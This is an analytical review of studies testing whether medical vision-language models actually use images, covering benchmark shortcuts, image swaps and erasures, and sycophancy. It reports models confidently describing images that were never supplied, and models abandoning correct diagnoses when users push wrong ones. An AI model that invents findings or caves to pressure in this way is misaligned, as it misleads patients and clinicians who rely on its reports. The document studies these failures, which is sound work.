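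In one of these questions, the image showed dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin. The other options were carcinoid syndrome, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. All five models in the table chose correctly with the image. Without it, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini still chose dermatomyositis. They did so again after the researchers shuffled the options, so they were not just favouring a particular answer letter. o3 chose endocarditis. GPT-4o replied that it could not view the image and asked for a description. When the researchers replaced carcinoid syndrome with "Unknown", which was now the appropriate answer, none of the models chose it.

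The options may have revealed the answer. Question writers pick wrong options that resemble the right one, and picture quizzes tend to use diseases with a striking appearance. The quizzes are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with diseases from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the same as chance. The models therefore needed the original set of options, either to recognise the question or to work out the answer from what the options had in common.

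GPT-4o's 3.4% reflects refusals, which the scoring counted as errors. It lost only one point on the JAMA cases, where it could reason from the text, and mostly declined to answer when it could not. Most clinicians would probably do the same. But it was not fully consistent, and answered "subdural hematoma" to a question about a brain malformation asked without the image. All the prompts asked for the chosen option and nothing else, which discouraged the models from mentioning a missing image, but only GPT-4o regularly did so anyway.

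### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) removed the multiple-choice format and the instruction to pick an answer. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and skin lesions to number plates and paintings. The researchers sent each question through the API with no image and no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to questions that could be mistaken for general-knowledge questions.

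GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average.

The models described the missing images in detail. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report of clear lungs and a normal heart. Gemini 3 Pro described a large acute stroke in the left half of the brain on an MRI that did not exist. For the same absent microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Some questions suggested what to find. The MRI question asked for signs of acute infarction, and a question about a retinal photograph asked for signs of diabetic retinopathy, which Gemini 2.5 Pro described.

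An automated judge can miscount, particularly if it is given only the reply. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compared human labels with those of a judge that used the same instructions but ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The judge counted too many mirages overall, mostly when the model had been shown the wrong image. Its labels matched the human ones well when the image was blank, which is closer to the Phantom-0 set-up. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 60%.

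The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark tests, most rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that advantage. A patient who forgets to attach a photograph in a chat app is thus less likely to get a mirage than the headline rate implies. The risk is greater in hospital software that states an image is attached but fails to send it.

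Asadi and colleagues tested which diseases Gemini 3 Pro invents when it has no image to read. They asked it to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a heart tracing), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. Each prompt said that an image was attached, although none was. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most frequent single results, but replies naming a disease outnumbered them overall. Many of the diseases were urgent or serious, such as heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma.

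This skew towards disease was found in one model, using a prompt that asked for a diagnosis, which makes disease a more likely answer. GPT-5's report of a normal chest X-ray shows that mirages can also be falsely reassuring. Neither result shows whether a model that does have an image errs towards disease or towards normal findings.

### The mirage score

For tests with right and wrong answers, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

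mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. It scored 61.5% with images. Its mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, is therefore 0.71.

The researchers tested four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models retained 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

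These percentages are easy to misread because guessing alone produces a substantial mirage score. MicroVQA questions have five options, so a model that scored 61.5% with images and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 0.33. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing, for both of GPT-5.1's accuracies, lowers its mirage score to 0.57 (23.8 ÷ 41.5). Guessing raises the score more on yes/no questions, which make up much of the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scored 70% with images on such questions and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 0.71, the same as GPT-5.1's on MicroVQA.

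In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, scored 68.8% on 2,548 chest X-ray questions. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% without the images, which is 80% of Gemma-4-26B's accuracy. But answering "No" to every question scores 52.0%, or 76% of Gemma-4-26B's accuracy, so the text-only model was only about three points better than a fixed answer.

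Researchers have also drawn different conclusions from similar numbers. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) tested small open models on medical questions where random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 36.5% without images, and the paper presents this drop as confirmation that the model uses visual information. By the definition above, the model's mirage score is 0.68, close to GPT-5.1's 0.71 on MicroVQA. The two readings are compatible, because a model can use the images and still get much of its score from the text.

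### A claim that the paper's own counts contradict

Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark tested, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy gained from images. This is equivalent to every mirage score being above 0.5. The paper gives image-free counts for three of the models, so readers can check the claim on two medical benchmarks. One of these, MedXpertQA-MM, has 2,000 specialist-level medical questions with five options each.

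| Model and benchmark | Right without images | Without images | With images | Gain (points) | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 456 of 1,042 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MicroVQA | 468 of 1,042 | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 335 of 1,042 | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 877 of 2,000 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 | 0.67 |
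| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 984 of 2,000 | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 758 of 2,000 | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 | 0.49 |

The claim narrowly fails for Gemini 3 Pro on both benchmarks. Without images, the model would have needed to score 34.4% on MicroVQA, 2.3 points more than it did, and 38.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, one point more than it did.

A difference in prompts could explain the mismatch. The paper's listed benchmark prompts include the dataset's name, and in a separate experiment, including it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these two benchmarks. If the counts came from runs without the name and the published mirage scores from runs with it, both could be correct. This is a guess, because the paper does not specify which prompt produced the counts. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain gaps this small.

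The counts are harder to reconcile with the average of 70–80%. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, they give Gemini 3 Pro a mirage score of 0.55. To average even 0.70 over all six benchmarks, the model would need about 0.90 on the remaining three. On these counts, the model with the highest accuracy also depended most on the images. This fits the results of the Japanese exam, where images helped Gemini 3 Pro much more than GPT-5.1.

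### Accuracy when models are told to guess

To find questions that need no image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with silently leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess on all three benchmarks, MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, silent removal gave higher accuracy in 23, lower in five and the same in two.

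The researchers suggest, as an inference that needs testing, that the model works in two different ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question, but when it proceeds as if an image were present, it also picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark. The drop could have a simpler explanation. The added instruction also asked the model to write a reason for its choice, so the drop could come from the different wording or the required explanation.

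Under either explanation, designers who screen questions with a "best guess" prompt will miss some that models can answer from the text. MicroVQA's designers used this kind of screening, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 43.8% of its questions without images.

### A text-only model that beat radiology residents

Asadi and colleagues trained a model without vision to find out how much of a benchmark it could learn. They used ReXVQA, which Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) built from 160,000 chest X-ray studies. It has about 696,000 four-option questions, which GPT-4o wrote from the radiologists' reports without seeing the X-rays.

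The researchers further trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers with the images removed. The model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is tiny by current standards. Alibaba released it about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the benchmark. On held-out test questions, the further-trained model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the human average by more than 10%. Its explanations were comparable to those of models that were given the X-rays, and sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

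In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites this result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The result most clearly exposes a fault in the benchmark. GPT-4o wrote both the benchmark questions and the 100,000 questions used to train the small model, so the small model could learn patterns in its questions, such as which findings tend to appear as wrong options. The frontier models and the human readers had no comparable practice in the experiment. The result does not show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays.

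The human comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because ReXVQA's published human scores come from three radiology residents, who were still in training. They read 200 cases, and the best of them scored 77.3%. They were answering questions that GPT-4o had derived from someone else's report. In an early review of 120 questions, Pal and colleagues found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer, so they revised their question-writing process.

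Answer options alone can carry a lot of information about the correct answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to answer from the options and information about each question's source, without seeing the image or the question. It scored 51.7% on JAMA cases, where chance was 25.0%.

### B-Clean and its limits

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Researchers first run every model they want to compare on the whole benchmark without images, and delete each question that at least one of the models got right. They then compare the models on the remaining questions with images.

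This procedure, run with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro. The best image-free score on MicroVQA was 45%, so the share of questions removed should not be read as the share that any one model can answer without the image.

Lucky guesses alone would remove many questions. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that all three get a question wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so guessing would remove 49% of the questions. With ten models, it would remove 89%. The cleaned benchmark therefore shrinks as more models are compared, even if the text contains no clues to the answers.

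The models did better than chance, but they often answered different questions correctly. If their correct answers on MicroVQA had been unrelated to one another, B-Clean would have removed 79% of the questions, very close to the actual 77%. If the models had all been answering the same group of questions from the text, their correct answers would have overlapped much more, and B-Clean would have removed fewer questions. Many of the removed questions were probably ones that a single model happened to get right. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied the B-Clean rule to five other models. It flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, less than the 70% expected if all five had guessed at random, although one of the five often returned no answer.

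B-Clean also removes questions on which images helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, 185 more than without them. Only 37 of those 641 correct answers were among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept. The removed questions therefore accounted for about 148 of the 185 additional correct answers.

Accuracy on the cleaned sets varied widely:

| Model | MicroVQA, full / cleaned | MedXpertQA-MM, full / cleaned | MMMU-Pro, full / cleaned |
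|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% / 15.4% | 65.5% / 41.1% | 76.0% / 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% / 22.1% | 65.9% / 39.1% | 68.0% / 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% / 23.2% | 77.8% / 52.3% | 81.0% / 72.8% |

On MMMU-Pro, the models correctly answered about 70% of the questions that none of them had got right without images, which is strong evidence that they used the images. Their close-to-chance score on MicroVQA overstates their weakness, because the cleaning keeps only questions that every model got wrong from the text alone, so the image always has to overcome a wrong answer suggested by the text.

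Asadi and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. But on the cleaned sets they were only 2.0 and 1.1 points apart, differences that could easily be due to chance, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout. The researchers warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

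Other groups have tried to build new benchmarks that are hard to answer from the text alone, or to repair existing ones. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions on three-dimensional brain MRI, balances its "yes" and "no" answers and removes wording that hints at the source of the scan. Text-only accuracy fell to 44.6%, 5.1 points above chance. However, clinicians averaged only 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions.

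Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired three benchmarks to produce 1,000 questions, on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%. Accuracy so far below chance again means that the text leads models towards wrong answers. With the images, accuracy was still only 26.6%. The researchers classified 70 of the models' errors and attributed 29 to faults in the questions or data.

### When inferring from text is legitimate

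Doctors also use text, and can reasonably suspect lung cancer in the 61-year-old smoker before seeing the X-ray. The same inference is reasonable for a model, and a high score without images may reflect many such inferences. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that clinical context is a shortcut only when it lets a model bypass the skill that a question is meant to measure.

Asadi and colleagues reply that a grounded model should decline to answer and ask for the missing image. They add that these benchmarks are meant to measure visual understanding, so a high score from text alone defeats their purpose. They do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

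The argument about purpose is sound, and it applies to the benchmarks regardless of what the models are doing. The argument about declining is weaker for the multiple-choice tests because most of the prompts told the models that they must select an answer, so a model that did so was following instructions. Phantom-0 provides better evidence because it did not require an answer. It also separates inference from invention. The smoker's history justifies suspecting cancer, but not describing an irregular nodule in the upper right lung.

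Taking the image away cannot show whether the model used the image in a particular answer when it was present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that researchers cannot tell from the output alone whether such an answer was a mirage. They can compare it with the answer the model gives without the image, but the two may match either because the model ignored the image or because the image confirmed what the text suggested.

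### Retests on later models

Ahmed and colleagues asked five models the same questions with and without images. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout. The table averages their results on the five benchmarks devoted to medicine or microscopy.

| Benchmark | Format | Declined when image missing | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image |
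|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | Yes/no and open | 36% | 31% | 67% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | Yes/no and open | 37% | 28% | 46% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-ray) | Multiple choice | 13% | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Multiple choice | 0% | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (specialist) | Multiple choice | 3% | 41% | 43% |

The models declined to answer far more often when they had no list of options to choose from. Images also raised accuracy much more on VQA-RAD and PathVQA than on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, the two hardest multiple-choice sets. The small gains on those two sets don't hold for every recent model, since images raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores on them by 37 and 40 points in the MIRAGE study. The retest limited most replies to 128 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the image-free questions, so the results are weak evidence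 about that model.

In a larger test of open models, Wang and colleagues used 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 62.6% with everything supplied, 54.0% without the image, and 43.8% with the image and answer options but not the rest of the question. Removing the question text therefore lowered accuracy more than twice as much as removing the image. Part of that larger drop is unavoidable, because a model may not know what to decide without the question.

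Models with similar scores on a benchmark can differ sharply in how much they depend on its images. *PathoJev* (2026) reports results for two sizes of a specialised pathology model. Without images, the smaller model's score on PathVQA fell from 94.6% to 62.1%, while the larger model's fell only from 95.1% to 86.2%, so the larger model could answer far more of the benchmark from text. On 90 MedXpertQA questions that included a patient's history, the smaller model scored slightly higher without images (28.9%) than with them (25.6%), a difference of three questions.

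*IMCBench* (2026) simulates patients' conversations with chatbots rather than using exam questions. It tested the strongest model from each of several families, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 150 scenarios with and without the image, and with and without the patient's records. Removing the records lowered the safety ratings of the models' advice more, on average, than removing the image. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 used visual features most actively in its reasoning about safety.

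## Tests that change the image or the question

Researchers test whether a model uses an image it is given by asking a question twice and changing one thing the second time. Some changes should alter the answer, such as replacing an X-ray that shows fluid around the lung with one that does not. Others should make no difference, such as listing the same five options in another order.

These tests change the image or the question and keep everything else the same, so a difference between the two answers comes either from the change or from the model's ordinary variation between runs. The tests can show that an answer depends on an input, but not that the model used the input as a clinician would. An answer that stays the same is sometimes correct both before and after the change.

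### Paired questions about one image

In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2025) kept the image the same and changed the question. Their benchmark, ProbMed, has 57,132 questions on 6,303 X-rays, CT images and MRI images. Most of the questions come in pairs, one about something the image shows and one about something it does not. For a CT image with a mass in the right temporal lobe of the brain, one question asks whether there is a mass in that lobe, and the other asks whether there is one in the right thalamus. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

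In a test of 100 such pairs, a model that always answers yes gets the 100 true questions right and the 100 invented ones wrong, so it scores 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses yes or no at random also scores about 50% on single questions, but it gets both answers right in about 25% of pairs.

Yan and colleagues tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

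| Model | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4V | 75.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 75.1% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 68.4% | 40.2% |
| LLaVA-v1 | 55.8% | 19.3% |

Much of the drop from one column to the next occurs because two questions are harder to get right than one, not because models have a habit of saying yes. If GPT-4o's errors were random, its 76.3% on single questions would give about 58% on pairs, which is close to its actual score. LLaVA-v1 scored 19.3% on pairs, well below the 31% that the same calculation gives. On pairs about specific findings, it scored 0.35%, almost exactly what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

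GPT-4o recognised the type of scan in 97.0% of cases but scored only 29.3% on findings and 24.1% on their positions. The paper puts random guessing at about 36% for both, which is higher than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each question in a pair, probably because some images have an unpaired question. A model can get some information from the images and still score below random guessing, because both answers in a pair must be right and a model that strongly favours one answer often gets one of them wrong. This bias also differed between models. Of GPT-4V's errors on findings, 52% came from denying something present and 42% from accepting something invented. Of Gemini Pro's errors on positions, 77% came from accepting an invented position.

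A model can still pass some of these pairs without using the image. If the invented finding is rare in brain scans, "no" is a good guess from the question alone. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) makes this objection to every benchmark that keeps the image fixed, and argues that researchers should change the image and keep the question fixed.

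### Swapped and blank images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, March 2026) tested the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two versions given further training by reinforcement learning. This training rewarded the model whenever its final answer matched the reference answer, regardless of how it reached that answer. One version trained on about 23,000 text-only medical questions and the other on medical questions with images. Each of the three models answered 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks, with the right image, with a plain grey square, and with another image picked at random from the same benchmark.

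The researchers defined these measures:

- The visual reliance score is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the swapped one.
- The blank drop is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the grey square.
- Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change after the swap, whether or not they are correct.
- The hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of responses that make a visual claim and keep the same answer after the swap.

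Software counted a visual claim when the model's explanation used observational words, such as "visible" or "irregular", and added a detail that was not in the question.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on text | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance score (points) | 12.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Blank drop (points) | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
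| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Responses with a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Visual claim and unchanged answer | 38% | 40% | 43% |

The model made visual claims in 68–74% of responses. In 38–43% of all responses, it made such a claim and then gave the same answer for a different image. These cases made up 53–61% of the responses with a visual claim.

Reinforcement learning on images raised accuracy slightly but made answers less sensitive to the image. The 2.3-point gain in accuracy could be chance. The fall in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, since it amounts to about 34 of the 400 answers. It is also plausible, because a reward for correct answers alone does not favor using the image over using a pattern in the questions.

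The last measure can label a claim "hallucinated" even when the image supports it, because the software never checked the claims against the images. For example, a model might correctly describe clear lungs, answer that there is no effusion, and correctly give the same answer for the next patient. An unchanged answer is evidence against a model only if the correct answer has changed. If 80% of the X-rays in a test show no effusion, a perfect reader would give the same answer for two random X-rays 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

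In one test, Zafar and colleagues replaced an abdominal CT with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. The model trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but still called the liver's size and shape normal. The model trained on images declined to judge. It did better here, despite its lower average sensitivity.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. On the VQA-RAD questions, training on images cut sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised the visual reliance score from 9 to 17 points. The simplest explanation is that fewer answers changed, but more of the changes were due to relevant content in the image. Zafar and colleagues suggest that better text shortcuts could explain the rise, but the text is identical in both conditions, so a shortcut that ignores the image would give the same answer in each and could not widen the gap. With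 only 100 questions, chance may also have contributed.

### The grounding scores of July 2026

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, July 2026) expanded the test, mainly to evaluate a new training method. Its results for the three earlier models match the March figures, so they are not an independent confirmation. The July paper also defines image sensitivity in reverse, as the share of answers that stay the same, so the original model's 48.2% becomes 51.8%.

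A more serious discrepancy is that a "shuffled" image is a different image from the same benchmark in the March paper, but the original image cut into small squares and rearranged in the July paper. These are very different tests, yet accuracy on shuffled images is the same in both papers for all three models, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The liver example fits the March description.

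The July paper adds a test in which the models received no image. The model trained on images scored 54.8%, only four points below its score with the right images, while the original model fell from 56.5% to 34.5%. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning strengthened answers based on text, although refusals by the original model could explain part of its larger fall.

The visual hallucination rate, another of the July measures, is the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one. The original model's rate was 14.0%. Despite its name, the measure does not detect invented findings, and luck alone can produce a similar figure. The original model got 43.5% of questions wrong with the real image. If it had guessed at random on those questions when shown the shuffled image, it would have got about half of them right with two options,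 for a rate of 22%, or a quarter with four options, for a rate of 11%.

The researchers also replaced images with close look-alikes. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on benchmarks of everyday images. This difference is hard to interpret because two similar chest X-rays often have the same correct answer to a given question. The researchers required each look-alike to have a different reference answer from the original image, but each reference answer belongs to that image's own question, so the correct answer to the original question could stay the same after the swap.

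Agreement between answers needs a similar correction for chance. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models' yes-or-no answers with and without the real image, averaged over 21 combinations of model and dataset. The answers matched in 60.4% of cases when the image was removed, 57.3% when it was replaced with a black image and 61.9% when it was replaced with a random one. Unrelated answers would match about 50% of the time, given how often the models said yes in each condition, so the excess is about 7 to 11 points. The real image still clearly mattered, since accuracy fell from 76.2% with it to 56.0% with a random one.

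### Swaps that make the old answer wrong

A better test controls whether the correct answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* describes such a test on open models. The researchers asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, then swapped in another patient's X-ray. In one version, the new patient matched the original patient on that finding, so the answer should stay the same; in the other, the two patients differed, so the answer should change. The table covers only questions the model answered correctly with the original X-ray.

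| Model | Answers changed, same status | Answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

A perfect reader would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen used the image, because their answers changed about twice as often when the new X-ray made them wrong as when it didn't. But they still kept about half of the answers that the new X-ray made wrong. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question.

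Mistral's answers did change with the image, but almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. Judged only on image sensitivity, it would look better than LLaVA-Med, although neither model's answers followed the finding. *ModaLens* (2026) swaps whole images while keeping all the text identical, and likewise describes its result as sensitivity to the image, not grounding in the finding.

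Errors in the labels may have made the models look slightly worse. The labels come from radiology reports, and two board-certified radiologists agreed with them on only 86% and 82% of 200 balanced cases. The models scored between 50% and 73%, so label errors cannot account for all of the models' errors.

The researchers also replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat. Gemma usually declined to answer, often pointing out that there was no chest in the picture. Qwen and MedGemma answered "no" to every question about a finding. Those answers are literally true, but they would be dangerous if hospital software had attached the wrong file.

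Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on commercial models. They took 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* quizzes and replaced each image with one that showed a disease listed among the wrong options, so that option became the correct answer. They found the new images through Google Image Search and checked them by hand.

| Model | Original image | Substituted image |
|---|---|---|
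| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. The scores also support a more favourable reading, because GPT-5 must often have changed its answer to match the new image. If it had ignored the image and repeated its original answers, it would have scored at most 17% after the substitution, but it scored 51.7%.

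The dermatomyositis question shows how much the results can depend on the replacement image. When Gu and colleagues replaced the original with an image of endocarditis, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all switched their answer to endocarditis. With an image of porphyria, no model answered correctly, and all but o4-mini answered "dermatomyositis". Those models may have memorized the published question, or the porphyria image may have been hard to tell apart from dermatomyositis. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutions may have changed the difficulty.

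### Covered and erased findings

Swapping a whole image changes the patient, the equipment and everything else in the picture. Covering or erasing only the finding is more precise, but it creates an artificial image.

In the chest X-ray study, the researchers put a black rectangle over a region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. As a control, they covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the matching position on the other side of the chest. Covering the finding changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 9.6% for the control. The figures were 33.5% and 15.3% for MedGemma, and 17.5% and 13.5% for Qwen. The marked region therefore affected the models' answers, but most correct answers stayed the same when it was covered.

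That does not prove those answers came from the text. The researchers ran the same test on a conventional classifier that receives only the image, and covering the marked region changed just 6.3% of its correct answers. Disease often leaves signs outside the marked region, and where a finding had several marked regions, the test covered only one at a time.

Gurram's test uses software that replaces the lesion with plausible surrounding tissue. On 31 October 2026 he gave nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, 219 images with a marked lesion. The images included colonoscopy pictures, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and brain MRI. For each image, the models received the original, a version with the lesion erased, and a control with an area of the same shape erased elsewhere. The question, such as "Is there a polyp?", stayed the same.

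The main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = share of erased images on which the model denies the finding or refers the case − the same share on control images

If a model denied the finding or referred the case for 60 of 100 erased images and 15 of 100 controls, its gap would be 0.45. A model that always answered yes, or always answered no, would score 0. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They answered correctly on 83% to 89% of images with the lesion intact, but still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of images with the lesion erased.

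Those last figures are not hallucination rates, as Gurram's check with human readers shows. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images were edited, could barely distinguish edited images from unedited ones. Yet they reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of images from which it had been erased, a rate within the models' range. The editing software may have left traces of disease around the lesion, or the question may have biased both the physicians and the models toward reporting a finding.

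The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings generally suggested that the erasures had worked. The commercial models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. But the physicians read only 32 erased images across all image types, so even this check used a small sample.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes edited brain MRI images. According to Gurram, the brightness of the tumour region in these images comes from a different type of MRI scan. No scanner would produce such an image in normal use, so a model's failure on one is weak evidence about errors on real scans.

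### Reordered and replaced options

Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question should not affect a model's accuracy. Gu and colleagues shuffled the options in the 175 quiz questions that clinicians had judged impossible without the image. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with the images and fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without them. Gu and colleagues attribute the fall to learned patterns in the order of the options, but say that the rise may be random variation. The two changes are similar in size, at eight and ten questions, so random variation could explain both.

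Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. When all four wrong options came from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9% with the images and fell to chance without them. GPT-5 therefore got enough information from the images to rule out unrelated diseases, but often not enough to distinguish similar ones. A clinician would also find unrelated options easier to rule out, so the rise in accuracy is not a fault in the model.

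### Wrong suggestions from the user

A user's mistaken opinion should not change what a model reports in an image. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users regardless of the evidence. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai tested for it in March 2026 on six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,151 questions from three medical benchmarks. After each correct answer, they suggested a wrong one and attributed it to a senior radiologist, a unanimous panel of five radiologists, or current guidelines.

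The table gives the share of correct answers that each model kept on VQA-RAD.

| Model | Senior radiologist | Panel of five | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2 | 21.5% | 32.6% | 36.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | 22.4% | 4.2% | 15.1% |
| MedVLM-R1 | 3.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| MedGemma | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-VL gave way every time on all three benchmarks, although it had assigned its original answers on VQA-RAD an average probability of 91%.

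Aranya and Desai also report a trade-off in which the models that hallucinated least were the most sycophantic. Their hallucination score measures uncertainty in the model's output, not the number of false statements, and is calculated from a slightly blurred and a heavily blurred copy of the image. The correlation between this score and sycophancy was −0.53 across 18 results, but those results came from only six models. When the results were averaged by model, the correlation was −0.49 and not statistically significant, so the trade-off remains a hypothesis.

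The test is also one-sided because every suggestion was wrong, so it cannot distinguish a model that weighs advice from one that accepts any suggestion. A fairer version would include correct suggestions after wrong answers. A small model that often misreads images would usually do well to defer to five radiologists, and a human trainee would at least look again. Aranya and Desai say that a model that kept its wrong answers when challenged would be just as unsafe, and that the ideal response is to re-examine the image.

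Earlier tests used other kinds of pressure. In a sample question from *EchoBench* (2025), the user supports a wrong diagnosis for an endoscopy image by citing medical blogs and online health communities, which a model has much less reason to trust than a panel of radiologists. According to Aranya and Desai, some medical models gave in to the user more than 95% of the time on that benchmark. In one prompt from *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025), the user warns that compression may have degraded the image and asks what the answer would be with a better one, without suggesting a diagnosis. A careful reader might reasonably become less certain after such a warning, so a changed answer is not clearly sycophantic.

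A model may change its diagnosis in response to any challenge, even one that suggests no alternative. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) studied diagnostic conversations that were not specific to images. Models adopted the patient's mistaken diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. They changed their leading diagnosis more often for patients who simply disagreed than for most patients who proposed an alternative. Larger models and those with medical training still changed their diagnoses, but less often.

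## Measurements inside the models and changes to their training

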